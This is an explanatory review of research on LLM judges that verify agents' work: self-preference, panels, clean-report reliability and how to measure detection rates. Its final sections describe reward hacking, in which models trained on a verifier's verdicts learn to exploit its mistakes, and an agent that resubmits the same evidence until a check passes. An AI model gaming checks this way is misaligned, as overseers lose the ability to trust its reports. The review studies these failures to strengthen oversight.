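By 2023, researchers had reported that models acting as judges favor their own work, a tendency called self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies that followed. In a 2024 study of news summaries, Panickssery and colleagues found a link between a model's ability to recognize its own summaries and its preference for them. But a model should prefer its own summaries if they are better. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues addressed this by using math, code and knowledge questions and focusing on cases where the judge's own answer was worse. The judges still tended to favor their own answers.

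Those cases may still confuse poor judgment with favoritism. A question that a model answered wrongly is probably one that it finds hard to judge, so it may prefer a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If s is the probability that the judge prefers a wrong answer to the better one, then

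self-preference = s(its own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

When this correction was applied to reproductions of four earlier studies, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. In a test on everyday requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, but only 6.8 points of that remained after the correction. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained. In Qwen2.5 models, the remaining effect increased with size, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 at 32 billion.

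Even the corrected figure can include cases where the model repeats a misreading rather than favoring its own work. A model that misunderstands a question writes an answer that fits the misunderstanding. As a judge, it may misunderstand the question the same way and prefer that answer to another model's wrong answer, which may come from a different misunderstanding. The user misses the error whether the cause is misreading or favoritism, but clearer wording could prevent the misreading and would do little about favoritism.

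*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar pattern when verifiers accept or reject single answers to questions about medical images. Every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even though it didn't know which model had written it. This held after controlling for how lenient each verifier was and how readily verifiers accepted each model's errors.

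Hiding the author's name is a weak safeguard. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

### Self-preference on single requirements

The tests of self-preference closest to an instruction check come from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models judged whether their own responses and those of other models met individual requirements. The requirements came from IFEval, whose instructions code can check, and from LiveCodeBench, where each requirement is a hidden test that a program should pass. Because code supplied the right answers, the researchers could compare how often each judge passed unmet requirements:

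ratio = share passed in its own work / average share passed in unrelated models' work

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows six of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
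| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only the results for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. So self-preference on plain instructions about form may be small.

The effect on LiveCodeBench was much larger for some models. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it made few mistakes about other models' code. If it had passed 2% of their failed tests, for example, it would have passed about 40% of its own.

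Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratios within groups of similar difficulty, to check whether a strong model's failures are harder to judge than a weak model's. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty doesn't explain its result. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, with an interval that includes 1.

Predicting whether a program will pass a test is quite different from checking whether an agent updated a changelog. A model that wrote faulty code presumably concluded that it would work, and may repeat the same reasoning when it judges the code. Much of the effect on LiveCodeBench could therefore come from repeated errors rather than favoritism.

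Some of the usual ways to improve a verifier didn't reduce self-preference. Asking the verifier about one requirement at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about the whole list, and more reasoning effort made no difference on IFEval. In a separate test on medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100. Self-preference in that test was comparatively small on the criteria about following instructions.

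### Why repetition has a ceiling

Running the same verifier again can catch omissions that it missed by chance, but not the ones it misses every time. Suppose a model never notices a share u of omissions, and each independent pass catches any of the others with probability q. If the user counts an omission as caught when at least one pass reports it, then k passes catch

(1 − u) × (1 − (1 − q)^k)

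As k grows, (1 − q)^k shrinks toward zero, so the detection rate approaches 1 − u but never exceeds it. The table uses u = 30% and q = 80%. The last column shows the detection rate a user would expect after measuring 56% in one pass and assuming that every omission is equally likely to be caught.

| Passes | Omissions caught | Expected if all were equally easy to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
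| 2 | 67% | 81% |
| 3 | 69% | 91% |
| 5 | 70% | 98% |

Three passes catch 69.4% of omissions, and adding more passes can't raise this above 70%. A majority vote of three passes would catch only 63%, because it discards any omission that only one pass reports.

Two passes over a set of known omissions are enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling. If one pass catches a share D1 on average, and two passes together catch D2, then

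q = 2 − D2/D1 and ceiling = D1/q

In the example, q = 2 − 0.672/0.56 = 0.8, and the ceiling is 0.56/0.8 = 70%. Real omissions won't divide neatly into two groups. If the verifier has a 5% chance per pass of noticing some of them, it will find those too after enough passes, so the true ceiling is higher than the estimate, but reaching it takes many passes.

The 30% is an assumption, but verifiers do make persistent errors. On about a fifth of the coding requirements in Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong verdict.

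Repeating a review in the same session may be worse than starting a new one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, not peer reviewed, in which a second round raised false alarms by 62% and found no more errors.

### Would a different model catch more?

A fresh copy of the agent's model can still be a useful verifier. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages the copy has over the agent: it can concentrate on one claim at a time, look up evidence the agent never saw, and compare several attempts at the same task. It can also use a list of checks that people wrote or that came from past failures, which can point it to a requirement that every attempt omitted.

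These advantages help a verifier catch oversights more than misreadings. If the checklist includes a changelog entry, a copy of the billing agent can open the file and see that the entry is missing. But if the copy believes that one test run satisfies "before and after", it will find that run and wrongly conclude that the agent followed the instruction.

Song tested whether a different model finds errors that a fresh copy of the same model misses. The test used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, probably written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors, some of which were missing functions. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one such review plus one by another model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the same model overlapped more (52%) than reviews by different models (37 to 46%).

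The second model's strength may matter more than its family. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than a fresh copy of the original model.

This experiment is only partly relevant to an agent's omissions. Song planted the errors, so they were not mistakes the original model tended to make, and a fresh copy was not especially likely to miss them. The fresh copies also received only the finished work, without the original request, so they couldn't check it against the instructions. The records of the same-model reviews lack the raw model output, which makes them hard to verify.

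The best evidence for using a different model as the verifier comes from a study by Peng and colleagues, in which three leading verifiers from different companies checked agents' work and their errors overlapped by only 16 to 21%. That figure combines misses with false alarms, and it measures overlap among the verifiers, not between a verifier and the agent.

### Do panels help?

A panel of several verifiers provides less evidence than the number of votes suggests. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent judges:

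effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6. The table shows results from three studies.

| Panel | What the judges decided | Average correlation | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 models from 7 families | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | Whether shop data was right | 0.36 | 2.6 |
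| 5 open models with 2 prompts each | Which response is better | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Which response is better | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading models and 5 open ones | Which response is better | 0.19 | 3.8 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the nine-model panel. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points, although a user would need labeled examples to identify that member. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

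Studies disagree on whether choosing judges from different model families helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the panel beat each judge on its own. But in Kohli's test, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.39, and choosing only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes to 1.9.

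Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found no benefit from combining leading models from different companies. The average correlation between these models was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

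Wrong labels could explain much of this. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges are each truly right 96% of the time, with independent errors. They will appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will correlate at about 0.46, because they all get marked wrong on the same faulty labels. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed their estimate, but they report this for the weaker open models, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Faulty answer keys could similarly exaggerate how much accurate models share errors on multiple-choice questions.

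Label quality probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Kohli used labels from 100 people per item, and even on items where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent votes.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak models gave more independent votes but not always better verdicts. The errors of leading models and those of open models had a correlation of only 0.07. On one dataset, the mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%. On a harder dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

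The tests on single requirements give some support for using a panel of models as the verifier. Pombal and colleagues had one model from each of five families vote on whether IFEval requirements were met. Voting reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and the panel was at least as accurate as its individual members. Including good judges mattered more than including judges from different families.

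Adjusting a panel's votes for shared errors adds little beyond weighting the judges by accuracy. Kuai and colleagues raised a three-judge panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2% by giving less weight to judges whose errors were linked to each other or to the model under review. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone raised it to 88.1%.

### One flag or a majority?

Most studies of verifier panels use a majority vote, which is a poor rule for finding omissions. If one verifier reports that a required changelog entry is missing, a person can check the file, even if two other verifiers passed the requirement. A more useful measure is how often at least one verifier reports an omission.

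Suppose two verifiers each miss a share m of omissions, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. Both will miss the same omission with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 40%, the pair's detection rate depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | At least one verifier catches the omission |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 79% |
| 0.56 | 71% |
| 1 | 60% |

A second verifier would raise the detection rate by 11 points even at a correlation of 0.56, the highest average in the table of panels above. The correlations in that table come from other tasks and cover every kind of error, so the correlation for skipped instructions could be higher or lower.

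A second verifier also adds false alarms. If each verifier wrongly flags 5% of met requirements and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag nearly 10%, or two or three out of 25. A person will look at any requirement the first verifier flags, so the second needs to run only on those the first passed, which saves money.

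## How much does a clean report prove?

Even two verifiers miss some omissions, so a clean report (one with no flags) leaves some chance that the agent skipped something. That chance depends on the probability p that the agent fails to meet a requirement, the verifier's detection rate r and its false-alarm rate f. For now, we assume that requirements are independent.

A verifier can pass a requirement in two ways. Either the agent met it and the verifier raised no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f), or the agent failed to meet it and the verifier missed the failure, which has probability p(1 − r). If the verifier passes all n requirements, the probability that the agent really met all of them is

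[(1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − r))]^n

Take a task with 20 requirements and p = 5%. Before any check, the chance that the agent met everything is 0.95^20, or 36%. When Gemma-4-31B saw only the relevant passage in the *LIFT* study, it had r = 0.423 and f = 0.026. A clean report from that verifier raises the chance to

[0.925 / (0.925 + 0.029)]^20 = 54%

With r = 0.9 and the same f, it would be about 90%.

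Out of 100 such tasks, the agent completes 36. The Gemma verifier gives 21 of those a clean report and wrongly flags something in the other 15. It also gives a clean report to 18 of the 64 incomplete tasks. The user therefore sees 39 clean reports, of which only 21 are right.

The table shows how the result changes with the agent's failure rate and the verifier's detection rate, for 20 requirements and f = 0.026.

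| Chance that the agent fails each requirement | All met, before the check | After a clean report, r = 42% | r = 60% | r = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82% | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 54% | 65% | 90% |
| 15% | 4% | 14% | 25% | 70% |

A clean report is most trustworthy when the agent was already reliable. False alarms make clean reports rarer but hardly affect how trustworthy they are. With no false alarms (f = 0), the 54% only rises to 55%.

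### When requirements are not independent

An agent's failures probably cluster in some tasks, which makes a clean report better evidence. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per requirement, and half are hard, with a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the agent now completes 48% of all its tasks and 69% of the tasks that get a clean report from the Gemma verifier.

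A clean report is weaker evidence if the agent tends to skip the requirements that the verifier overlooks. In the earlier example of 20 prominent and 10 obscure requirements, a user who tested the verifier on omissions spread evenly across them would measure a detection rate of 73%. With that rate, the agent's average failure rate of 8% and no false alarms, the formula gives a 50% chance that the agent met all 30 requirements. Applying the formula to each group with its own rates lowers that chance to 24%.

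A verifier's misses can also cluster in a few reports. Suppose it catches every unmet requirement in nine tasks out of ten and passes everything in the tenth, perhaps because the record exceeded its context window. Its average detection rate is 90%, but after a clean report, the chance that every requirement was met is now 78%, because the verifier always gives a clean report when it fails this way.

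*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged no conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model judged each conversation, but the pass-or-fail check did not use its scores. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, and none of those notes caused a failure.

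Software can also count a missing verdict as a pass. The AGI Company's *The judge*, a set of rules for judging agents that operate phones, mentions two earlier versions of its safety rule that passed a run when the software could not read the verdict. It is safer to call a report clean only if it contains an explicit verdict for every item on the checklist.

### Testing a verifier with planted omissions

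Detection rates differ so much between studies that a user should measure r on their own tasks. One way is to plant omissions in work that is known to be complete:

1. Collect tasks in which a person has confirmed that the agent met every requirement.
2. Pick one requirement per task at random and remove whatever satisfies it. For the changelog, this means deleting the edit from the record and the files, along with any later output that mentions it.
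3. Run the verifier on the altered and original versions, with the prompt, model and settings of normal use.
4. Count a catch only if the verifier flags the chosen requirement. Flags on the original versions are false alarms.

Picking requirements at random matters because a person choosing by hand may favor important ones, whose absence can be easier to notice. In the medical notes that Fox and colleagues studied, the best simple judge scored 0.68 when the missing fact was critical and 0.57 when it was peripheral. Guessing would score 0.5.

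Suppose the verifier catches 24 of 30 removals. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, gives the range of detection rates compatible with that result. With m removals, an observed rate r and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[r + z²/(2m) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

Here the interval for the catch rate runs from about 63% to 90%. In the 20-requirement example, the chance that the agent met every requirement, given a clean report, could then be anywhere from 67% to 90%. Even if the checker caught all 30 removals, the lower limit of the interval would be 89%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of 80% would take about 250 removals.

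These figures assume independent tests, so 30 removals from three tasks are weaker evidence than 30 from different tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals. A user with few tasks could likewise resample whole tasks.

A high detection rate can be meaningless unless the judge is also tested on the original records, without planted faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in agents' records and tested several judges on both versions. One small judge flagged every record in which the agent had used the wrong tool, but it also flagged every clean record. Another judge, which assessed only outcomes, flagged 34% of the wrong-tool records and 33% of the clean ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling whether the fault was present.

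An average over all kinds of faults can also hide a complete failure on one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check. A majority vote of judge models caught 87% of all the faults, or 97% when combined with a rule-based checker. The rule-based checker also flagged similar omissions in nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision.

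### Why real omissions may be harder to catch

A verifier may do much better on planted faults than on real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that checks the answers a model gets by querying a database. Checks by a judge model stopped 70 to 90% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but the system's overall score stopped only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The system also stopped between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls. If those controls are typical, it stopped the model's own errors hardly more often than correct answers.

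One reason for such a gap is that a planted omission leaves out all the work on a requirement, while an agent often does part of it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges could catch false claims planted in the material that models used to answer questions. The judges caught 84.6% of the answers that gave only the false claim, but only 66.7% of those that gave both the false claim and the original one. A half-updated changelog could similarly confuse a verifier.

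Planted faults can each look realistic without matching the mix of faults that occurs in practice. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of the model-written faulty programs for students' work. But the model mostly wrote programs with a single clear-cut mistake, while the students' mistakes were more varied and harder to classify. Planting omissions evenly across a checklist has a similar weakness, because an agent skips some kinds of requirement far more often than others.

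Removing work from a correct record also can't reproduce a misreading. An agent that misread requirement 4 may explain its reading in the record and persuade the verifier too. A correct record with the first test run deleted contains no such explanation.

A more natural test than deleting a step from a finished record is to withhold an instruction from the agent, then give the verifier the full set. If the withheld instruction is to update the changelog, the agent will usually produce a coherent record without a changelog entry, and no gap from editing will reveal the omission. Someone still has to confirm that the agent didn't add an entry anyway. This test doesn't reproduce cases where the agent misreads an instruction either, so it can only supplement a check of real failures.

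### Reading a sample of passed work

The most direct way to measure how often clean reports are correct is to have a person check a random sample of the tasks that received them. If 40 of 50 are complete, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 67% to 89%. This estimate doesn't assume that requirements are independent, and it counts failures on instructions that both the agent and the verifier misread, provided the person reads them correctly.

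Checking single requirements is quicker but takes a large sample. If a person checks 100 passed requirements and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3% (a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size). At that rate, the chance that the agent met all of 20 requirements would be only 54%, the same as after a clean report from the Gemma verifier. Lowering the limit to 0.5%, which would raise that chance to 90%, takes 600 passed requirements with no failures.

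A sample of passes also makes it possible to estimate the detection rate on natural failures. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 requirements and flags 46, and a person finds that 21 of the flags are right. The person then checks 200 of the 954 passes and finds 6 failures, or 3%. That suggests about 29 failures among all the passes, so

r = 21 / (21 + 29) = 42%

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 6 failures. The passes could contain anywhere from 13 to 61 failures, so r could be between about 26% and 61%. If the user checked only the flags, they would never find the misses.

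People miss failures as well. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. A person checking an agent's work should therefore go through the requirements one by one, preferably before seeing the verifier's verdicts.

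### Correcting the flagged rate

A user who runs many tasks may want to know how often the agent really fails a requirement. The share that the verifier flags, a, is the wrong figure because it leaves out misses and includes false alarms:

a = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If the Gemma verifier flags 10% of an agent's requirements, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.026) / (0.423 − 0.026), or about 19%.

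The uncertainty in this estimate has three sources: the sample of work that the verifier checked, and the human labels used to measure r and f. With N checked requirements, U labeled unmet ones and M labeled met ones, the variance is approximately

[a(1 − a)/N + p² × r(1 − r)/U + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/M] / (r − f)²

With N = 1,000 and the 78 unmet and 227 met cases from LIFT, the 95% interval around 19% is roughly 10% to 27%. Checking more work with the verifier reduces only the part of the uncertainty that depends on N, so beyond some point only more human labels will narrow the interval.

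Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten cases of each kind, then labeling more of whichever kind narrows the interval most. For the Gemma verifier and an agent that fails 5% of requirements, this means about six met cases for every unmet one, because false alarms on the many met requirements can easily outnumber the few real failures. A user who mainly wants to know how much a clean report proves should collect unmet cases instead, because that depends almost entirely on r.

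The correction fails if the verifier flags a smaller share of the work than its false-alarm rate, f, because the estimated failure rate, p, comes out negative. A negative result may mean that the agent rarely fails, or that f was lower on this work than in the test. If a verifier flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, the correction can't recover the 23 defects from the flagged rate.

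The correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns about using the same error rates for different models. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, r − f was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. In one subject, a correction that used shared error rates for the two models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence.

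Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the proportion of failures changes, as long as r and f stay the same. Fiedler's example shows how much they can change. Error rates can also vary with the difficulty of the work, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that labeled cases chosen for convenience will then give the wrong correction. So a user should measure r and f on a random sample of the agent's ordinary work, and again after changing the agent.

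With such a sample, another method is available that holds up better when the verifier is poor. It starts from the failure rate that people found and adjusts it for the difference between the sample and the rest of the work:

p = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

PPI++ sets the weight λ to reduce the variance, and a verifier that carries little information gets a weight near 0. If people find that 6% of the sampled requirements are unmet, and the verifier flags 5% of the sample and 7% of all the work, then a λ of 0.5 gives an estimate of 6% + 0.5 × (7% − 5%) = 7%. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's intervals stayed close to their intended 95% reliability even with weak judges.

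### Revising until the verifier is satisfied

A user can send the flags back to the agent and repeat the check until the report is clean. Suppose the agent repairs everything the verifier flags without breaking anything else, and the verifier misses the same failures every time. With the Gemma verifier and 20 requirements, the chance that the agent ends up meeting all of them is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.577)^20 = 56%

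Revision raises the share of tasks that meet every requirement from 36% to 56%. But all 100 tasks now end with a clean report, compared with 39 before any revision, and 44 of them still contain an unmet requirement. More rounds won't help, because the verifier can't find the remaining failures.

If the verifier's verdicts on the same evidence vary, more rounds make it more likely that a requirement passes by chance. Suppose the agent keeps resubmitting the same single test run for requirement 4, and the verifier rejects it 90% of the time. The chance that it passes at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and one pass is enough to end the loop if the rest of the report is clean. A flag should stay open until the agent supplies new evidence. It is also sensible to give the final check to a verifier that took no part in the revisions.

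Feedback helped the coding agents in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, but it can make work worse if the verifier doesn't know the instructions. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), answers revised on feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the constraints ended up worse than the originals, and on instruction-following tasks they got worse with each round.

### Training on a verifier's verdicts

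Developers can also train a model with a verifier's verdicts as the reward, which repeats the revision loop many thousands of times. The model then learns whatever leads to better verdicts, including habits that exploit the verifier's mistakes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the improvement was real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a reward based on the checklist items that a verifier marked as met. Three stronger models that were not used in training judged the same items. The researchers then took the items that the verifier had begun to pass and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

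| Verifier used in training | Subject | New passes rejected by the whole panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker verifier, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. The stronger verifier therefore made training much more useful, but it still rewarded some unmet items. The panel may make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers, and each setup had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

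The most common error, which accounted for about a third of the wrongly passed cases, was to accept one thing when an item required two, as a verifier might with the billing agent's tests. Both verifiers made nearly the same mix of errors, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

A model can also do better on the checklist while its answers get worse. After a model was trained with the stronger verifier on medical questions, judges with the checklist preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the prompts, but judges without the checklist preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The new answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the checklists are partly responsible, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should include and only about 9% to errors and things to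 avoid. An agent graded with such a checklist would get credit for the changelog entry but no penalty for an unrequested change to the database.

Purely mechanical checks are even easier to exploit. *LIFT* trained the same model on a set called IFTrain, whose rewards depend on wording and format. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. Some answers contained little besides the required words. Training on *LIFT*'s own tasks, which also reward content, did not have this effect.

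That training raised the model's score on LIFT's benchmark from 0.42 to 0.82, but its score on AdvancedIF rose by only about one point. The same Gemma judge supplied both the training reward and the benchmark scores for content, and in the human check it had marked more than half of the unmet requirements as met. Some of the gain on LIFT's benchmark may therefore come from answers that the judge wrongly marked as meeting a requirement.

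Researchers are trying several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides randomly chosen checklist items from the reward during training, so the model can't rely on a fixed list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups items that must hold together, so a model can't make up for failing one by meeting another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives verifiers known biases, which makes it easier to study how a model learns to exploit them.

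Training the agent can also make an earlier test of the verifier out of date. As the agent learns to avoid the failures the verifier catches, a growing share of its remaining failures will be ones the verifier misses. A verifier that caught 80% of failures before training could catch a much smaller share afterward, even if it hasn't changed.
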